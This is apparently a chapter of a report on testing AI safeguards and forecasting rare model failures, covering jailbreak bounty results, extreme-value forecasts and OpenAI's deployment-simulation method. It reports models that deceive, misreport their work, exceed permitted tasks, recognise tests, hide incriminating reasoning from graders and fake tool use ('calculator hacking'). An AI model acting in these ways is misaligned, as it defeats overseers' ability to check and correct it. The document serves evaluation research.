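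In each test, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five, and as universal if it got answers to all eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing, old design = 100 |
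|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is large, and the low refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker, because it depends on a single flaw found in about 1,700 hours of work. If the final version had been no better than the old design, the testers would have expected to find between three and four flaws in the same number of queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. It probably is better, but luck could account for the difference. The evidence that it beats the cascade is weaker still. The guarded models also differed between tests, and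 the researchers changed the questions and prizes along the way.

The old design did worse here than the 2025 prototype had. Four people found universal jailbreaks, taking an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. Nobody had found one in thousands of hours of trying against the prototype. Part of the reason may be that this version refused less than 0.1% of traffic, while the prototype refused 44%. Testing a very strict classifier is a poor way to predict how robust the same design will be once the developer has relaxed it enough to sell.

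Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one for the same system, with a good deal of effort and some automated tools. Whether the cascade passed therefore depended on who attacked it.

### Planning for reassessment

A direct test samples the attackers and methods available at the time. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects both to grow in number after release, so its fourth step is a plan for testing the safeguards again. Published defences that tested well have later failed against attackers who adapted to them, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

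Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that, after two years of research and experiments, the institute found that safeguards appeared to be getting better. Individual safeguards could still be getting worse with age, because a new one can be stronger on release than its predecessors were and then weaken over the following months if nobody maintains it.

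Developers can reasonably reply that they don't have to rely on one test. They can run bug bounties, keep their own red teams working and patch what either turns up, so that they repeatedly test the current safeguard against current methods. The AI Security Institute describes an approach in which the developer uses continuous evaluation or a jailbreak bounty to keep a running estimate of how hard its safeguards are to beat. The developer converts this into an estimate of risk and, if the risk becomes unacceptable, strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment. Anthropic says it can quickly adapt its constitution to cover newly discovered attacks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may track how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed, which could reveal a decline before a serious failure.

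Patching jailbreaks as they are found deals with much of the problem, provided the developer has kept the weights private and can still change the system. But attackers can still use each jailbreak between its discovery and the patch. Suppose they find a serious jailbreak every 60 days on average, and the developer takes 10 days to notice and fix each one. Someone can then bypass the safeguard about a sixth of the time, even though it passes a test after every patch. Halving the response time would halve this exposure, even if the classifier became no harder to beat.

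Before release, the developer can only guess at both of those numbers, so a plan to patch quickly relies on a forecast. Errors in that forecast are fairly easy to correct, since the first few incidents will provide real data. But most of that data will come from people who want a prize or are careless enough to get caught. An attacker with a working jailbreak and a serious plan has good reason to keep quiet. Each patch also changes the safeguard slightly, so the developer has to check again that it blocks the old attacks and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.

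### Deciding, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The AI Security Institute recommends writing down the justification, and sees value in letting outside experts criticise it and in publishing a version without the sensitive details.

A test at this point is useful only if a bad result can change the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, after bad results in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first.

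These were tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, not of safeguards against malicious customers. The mitigation that fell short was the model's own training, though it had worked in some respects. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. A developer that had looked only at this improvement would have released the model. Persistence and overstepping may be related, since a model that won't give up has more occasions to exceed its instructions, but the reports don't establish this.

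The case supports waiting until there is something to test. OpenAI measured the result of the training and held the model back, so it didn't need to predict how the training would turn out. It did so under some competitive pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model the same day. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

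OpenAI probably found it easier to hold the model back because it was giving up only one update to an existing product, and it had a replacement within two months. A company that faced a year's delay, or had no earlier model to sell, might have judged the same results less strictly. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so outsiders can't tell from this how far short it fell or whether the next version passed by much. A bad result of this kind is also easier to trust than a good one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

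A release test also could not prevent harm that began before the test. Asianet Newsable reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer during an internal cybersecurity exercise.

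## Can a small test predict failures at deployment scale?

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests of a safeguard and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. A safeguard that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

More testing lowers the bound slowly. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to bring it down to one in a million. At that rate, a service that answers billions of queries a day could still fail thousands of times daily. Counting failures also discards information, because it treats a query that nearly got a harmful answer the same as one that never would.

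### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use near misses to forecast rare failures. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A query's elicitation probability is its chance of producing a specified behaviour on a single try. A query that produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time will almost always look harmless if the developer tries it once, but it is much closer to causing a failure than one that does so once in a billion tries.

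Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. In a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest is roughly the "1-in-1,000 query", meaning that about one query in 1,000 is at least as risky. The tenth riskiest is roughly the 1-in-100 query. The method measures how fast the probabilities rise between these points and extends the trend to rarer queries.

To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can go on rising without ever implying a probability above 100%. They then look at S, the fraction of queries that score above a given level. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, allows only three basic shapes for the top end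 of a distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(score) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S at that point is 1/n, and so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, this gives

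Q = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q)). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* has a plus sign there.

Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee the Gumbel shape. Jones and colleagues argue for it partly by analogy with the regular laws that govern training, since searching through more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

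### A worked example

Suppose the 1-in-100 query succeeds 0.01% of the time (10^−4) and the 1-in-1,000 query succeeds 0.1% of the time (10^−3). If the scores lie on a straight line, the exponent shrinks in size by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Here it goes from −4 to −3, a drop of a quarter, so the next two exponents are −2.25 and about −1.69. The forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query is 10^−1.69, or about 2%. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give about 99%.

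Small errors in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the 1-in-1,000 query had succeeded 0.2% of the time, the forecast would have been about 6%, and at 0.05% it would have been about 0.6%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

The same line can be used to forecast different kinds of risk. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all n queries in deployment. Here it is about 2% for 100,000 queries. This risk matters most if an attacker who finds the best query can reuse or share it.

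*Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the researchers find the n at which the line crosses the threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million would elicit the behaviour at least 10% of the time.

*Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful output when users send each of the n queries once. It equals 1 minus the product of the queries' chances of not producing a harmful output. It can be high even when every query is fairly safe. If the line holds, the riskiest 1% of the 100,000 queries in the example have about a 40% combined chance of producing at least one harmful output, although the worst of them would probably produce one only about 2% of the time.

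### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information, and discarded any that contained the key word of the answer. They used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models Anthropic had made them from. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence.

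They then split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made a forecast from each evaluation set and compared it with the deployment set. As a baseline, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine the forecast for the extreme ones.

| | Straight line through top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
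|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries: average error, in powers of ten | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better on every measure, and its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a trillion makes little difference to a decision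 about one query.

The forecasts were more often too high than too low, which is the safer direction, but a developer who relied on them would still have been falsely reassured about a third of the time. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the researchers used 1,000 queries instead of 100.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring jailbreaks. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku each query 100 times, or 500 times where successes were very rare, and counted the replies that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of the worst query's success rate in deployments of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query worked more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. This is perhaps the most useful result for a developer, because the ordinary test would have given no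 clear warning.

They also tried the method on behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer to individual questions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

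These results come from models that are now old, and the simulated attackers were weak. One fixed prompt produced all the queries about a given substance, so the attackers never learned from refusals the way human red teams do. The deployments were also small enough for the researchers to run every query, which they needed to do to check the forecasts, so a developer could have tested at that scale directly instead of forecasting. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they tested extrapolations of at most three powers of ten, and going from a thousand queries to a billion is six.

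### Measuring rarer failures

The method needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and getting them by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. The probability of one fixed sentence is easy to calculate, but a model can word the same information in many other ways.

Researchers in low-probability estimation try to estimate how likely rare events are without waiting for them to happen. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied how often a model would produce a particular token across an artificial distribution of prompts. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they compared extrapolation with importance sampling, in which researchers choose inputs likely to cause a failure and then correct the result for that choice.

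Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They made a less safe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal, then collected answers from the copy. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a harmful answer. They could estimate a harmful-answer probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling.

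Their results also show that trying each request only once can miss many failures. They gave five fairly small, openly available models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once when they tried each request 10,000 times. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%. The ranking of the models could also change with the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 tries per request, and on more after that.

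Rewording a request also affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst wording. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

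*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using better estimates of elicitation probabilities in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues suggest the same for their own estimates, but they made their forecast differently. They put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set, and used the proportion below each risk level to predict the worst query in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split would have left almost every request with some wordings in both. Without a fitted line, the approach also can't predict a query riskier than the worst one in the test set. The study is good evidence that researchers can measure rare failures with less compute, but little evidence that they can extrapolate to a much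 larger deployment.

The importance-sampling method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outsiders don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, generates variations on them, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds pass that round's cut-off, the probability that a random prompt passes all three is one in a thousand.

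The researchers used this method on much newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they measured how often the models produced extremely long replies, which waste computing power, and didn't test for harmful instructions. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure for combining tokens, and the estimates vary a lot with its details. They caution that the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

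### Why the line can fail on real prompts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tested straight-line forecasts in a harder setting in May 2026. The researchers used real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

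In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the worst case among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. The example was chosen for its large error, the models were small by current standards, and an offensive first word is a much milder failure than weapons advice. But the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test, and this poor result comes from the closest thing to an independent check of the method on natural prompts.

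Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. The later researchers split the error into two parts to explain how it can go either way. The first comes from chance in which queries land in the test. With ten scores plotted in the usual way, this tends to push the forecast up. The second arises because the true pattern may not follow a straight line. The forecast is too low if the scores of the rarest queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly.

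The remaining source of error is a rare kind of query missing from the test, which always makes the forecast too low. If one query in 10,000 used a trick that nearly always works, a test of 1,000 would probably miss it. The line could then fit all the other queries perfectly and still forecast a worst-query risk of 2% for a deployment of 100,000 queries, when the true risk was close to 100%. A better curve wouldn't help, because the test contains no information about the trick. This may also explain why the method did better in the original study, where the queries about each substance came from one prompt and were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

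To solve this, the researchers trained the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. On an artificial task in which a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. But better forecasts don't necessarily mean a safer model. When they removed the restrictions that stopped training from making the model riskier, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on the largest ones.

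### Forecasting a mitigation's effect

A developer could forecast a mitigation's effect at scale by running the method on the same queries before and after adding the mitigation. Jones and colleagues didn't make this comparison. They included base models, which haven't yet been trained to refuse requests, but their reported error figures combine base and finished models.

Suppose the model in the earlier example already has its mitigation, and that without it, the 1-in-100 query succeeded 1% of the time and the 1-in-1,000 query succeeded 3.2% of the time.

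| Query | Before mitigation | After mitigation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1% | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3.2% | 0.1% | 32-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 14% | 2% | 7-fold |

A developer who looked only at the 1-in-100 query would expect the mitigation to cut the risk a hundredfold. For the worst query in a deployment of 100,000, the forecast reduction is only sevenfold. The two lines have the same slope in this example, but the gap narrows because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so the unprotected model has less room to get worse. The developer could see this before release by comparing the two forecasts, but not by averaging over the test queries.

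Some forecasting errors might cancel out in such a comparison. If both forecasts are too low by a factor of ten, the estimated percentage reduction in risk is still right. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that safety training can lower the risk from common queries more than the risk from a rare kind. Average risk then falls, but the forecast becomes less accurate because the test contains mostly common queries. The developer would overestimate how much the mitigation had reduced risk.

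A strong mitigation also leaves fewer failures to measure. If even the riskiest queries succeed only 0.01% of the time, trying each one 100 times will usually produce no successes, so the developer won't have ten scores to fit a line to. Importance sampling could help. The developer would also have to measure the whole system, because the probability that the model writes a harmful sentence doesn't account for a classifier that would block it.

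The most serious problem is that deployment queries may differ from test queries. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same source, but say that attackers may break this assumption by adapting to the model. A new mitigation makes this more likely because it gives attackers a reason to change their queries. A forecast based on the old queries might then be fair for the unprotected model but far too low for the protected one.

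Even a small difference between the test queries and the deployment queries can matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proves that two sets of queries can look almost identical by common statistical measures while their worst cases differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. In the password task, the squared forecast error rose from about 3 to 14 when the researchers tested only the mildest family of attacks and deployed the model against the others.

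A developer who can put an upper limit on the difference can partly correct for it. If queries at each high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can forecast as if the deployment were ten times as large. In the example, this raises the forecast worst-query risk from about 2% to about 5%. The developer might be able to estimate the limit for ordinary users from past conversations, but has much less evidence about attackers who haven't yet seen the new safeguard.

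Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries and updating the line as more queries arrive. The developer could then see whether those probabilities were getting close to a dangerous level. This could give enough warning to restrict access or strengthen the safeguard, provided attackers don't jump straight to a method that works.

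## Can replayed conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A forecast based on test queries can fail because real users ask for different things. A developer can reduce this problem by taking the queries from real users. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, a method it published in June 2026. It replays conversations people had with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The rate of bad replies is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

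In OpenAI's tests, the method was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common when the change was large. Its rate estimates were usually within a factor of two, but they were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same, and one was too low by a factor of 21.

### How a replay becomes a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a procedure in which the developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. The developer cuts each conversation off after the sampled message and has the new model reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for previously unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, which the developer adds to its list of known faults.

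For each fault, the developer then settles on a grader, which is a prompt that another model uses to recognise the fault. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

Freezing the graders stops the developer from adjusting them later to make the forecast look right, but it doesn't make them accurate. A grader that misses half of all lies will probably do so in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast could match the measured rate of lying even though both are too low. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it traced one poor score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, but its policies permit such translations.

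The researchers studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of what people do with the models.

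The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

They already had the outcomes for the earlier releases, so GPT-5.4 was the main test. They registered forecasts for it on March 6, 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. People had been using the model for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results are based on the April forecasts, which were therefore blind but not made before release.

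### How accurate the forecasts were

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* first checks whether its simulation can predict if a fault will become more or less common. It compares the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gave 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The paper reports that the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing test in 7 (54%).

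Three of the older test's six misses were on extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the older test seven, a much smaller difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% without mentioning that it covers only nine of the 20 faults. For large changes across all 20, the figure was 84%.

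Estimating the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

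That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so any forecast that puts the faults in roughly the right order will correlate well with the outcome. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, compared with 0.87 for assuming that each fault would stay as common as it was in the previous model, GPT-5.2.

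This no-change guess was the main baseline the researchers had set out to beat, and they didn't. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalises a forecast more when it gave the observed count a lower probability. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so there was no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall. The forecasts made in March, before release, had given nearly the same p-value (0.64).

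The average score depends heavily on a few common faults. If made-up facts were excluded from the average, the simulation would have come out ahead. It did come out ahead at first, partly because the researchers had miscopied the previous model's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They found and corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes.

The table converts some of the results for GPT-5.4 into the number of cases in 10 million conversations, counting one reply from each.

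| Fault | No-change guess | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 6,500 | 19,820 | 20,680 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 4,500 | 2,260 | 1,760 |
| Helping with violent crime | 2,500 | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| Making up facts | 26,770 | 12,720 | 32,230 |
| Extremist content | 90 | 130 | 460 |
| Calculator hacking | 1,100 | 170 | 3,520 |

Lying about tools became about three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A guess of no change would have been much closer. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but an error of that size would matter a great deal for a dangerous fault. Forecasts for five faults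 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

The researchers point out that the simulation beat the no-change guess for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They argue that these are the cases developers most need to get right. This is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, only where the simulation predicts a change. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulated rate differed from the previous model's real rate by a factor of more than 1.5 for eight faults. The simulation was closer to the truth for four of them, and the no-change guess was closer for the other four.

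The method's predictions were somewhat more accurate than rates estimated from the older test, with smaller errors for six of nine kinds of content. The p-value was 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can mispredict a new model's behavior because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This replay used the same model and conversations as real use, so any remaining difference between their results came mostly from the simulated environment. The researchers then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure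 the effect of the change in conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The two errors multiply, so the environment must have made the calculator hacking forecast wrong by at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this.

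Changes in traffic mattered less here, but they may be harder to fix. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

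OpenAI has since used the method before a real launch. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that family of models, forecasts the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol from conversations with GPT-5.5. It compares simulations of the new and old models, so that flaws in the environment that affect both equally cancel out. OpenAI predicted that the overall amount of disallowed content would stay about the same. Disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%, to 0.02%.

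When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with the same model, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. This suggests that the environment had improved, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release with a published check of blind forecasts. A developer that keeps improving its method needs to keep the old version running long enough to check that version's forecasts.

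### Replaying work that uses tools

Models now often work as agents that search files, run programs and send requests over the internet, sometimes taking hundreds of steps in one task. A replay needs a realistic response to each step. The original files may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

To deal with this, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulating model could look at the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

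To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a good result, although the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might notice more. The original conversation is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, which is when a forecast is most needed.

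When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare those forecasts with how GPT-5.5 actually behaved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the card's discussion of its alignment tests that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

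### Whether the model notices the replay

Evaluation awareness can make a mitigation look better than it is. OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider rules against scheming before they acted. In tests, covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3. But OpenAI cautioned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, so covert actions may have fallen less in real use.

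The researchers compared replayed conversations with real ones and with conventional tests in three ways. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judge whether it came from a test. They searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

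| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

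The replays look much more like real use than any of the conventional tests do. The first column shows only that a model can spot a conventional test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two columns come closer to measuring that, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down.

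Oddly, GPT-5.2 mentioned tests less often in replays than in real conversations. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that unexpected events, such as a tool returning an error, make models suspicious. Replays without simulated tools may have contained fewer of these events, in which case the lower rate is a sign that the replay environment was unrealistic.

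These replays also used GPT-5.2 to continue its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model would continue from another model's replies and might notice the difference in style.

Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way. This makes realistic replays more valuable, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, which graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. If a model stops revealing that it knows a claim is false, the predicted and observed rates of dishonesty could both fall, and the forecast would still appear accurate.

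### Replays with public data

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection used in the tests of straight-line forecasts. These date from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much weaker models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

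Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used the same data with a slightly different set of models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates in replays and the real rates. The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though nobody could have seen that fault in the original conversations. An outside auditor would usually have to grade without the chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

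Public data worked worst for six faults involving agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these faults were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 times, because these six make up most of the faults in that average. It is safer to conclude only that the errors were much larger. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained little that resembled an agent's work.

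Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with a reply. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Replies to ordinary prompts might therefore help predict serious misbehaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll think Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the agreement would show little about serious ones.

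### Rare faults and new kinds of use

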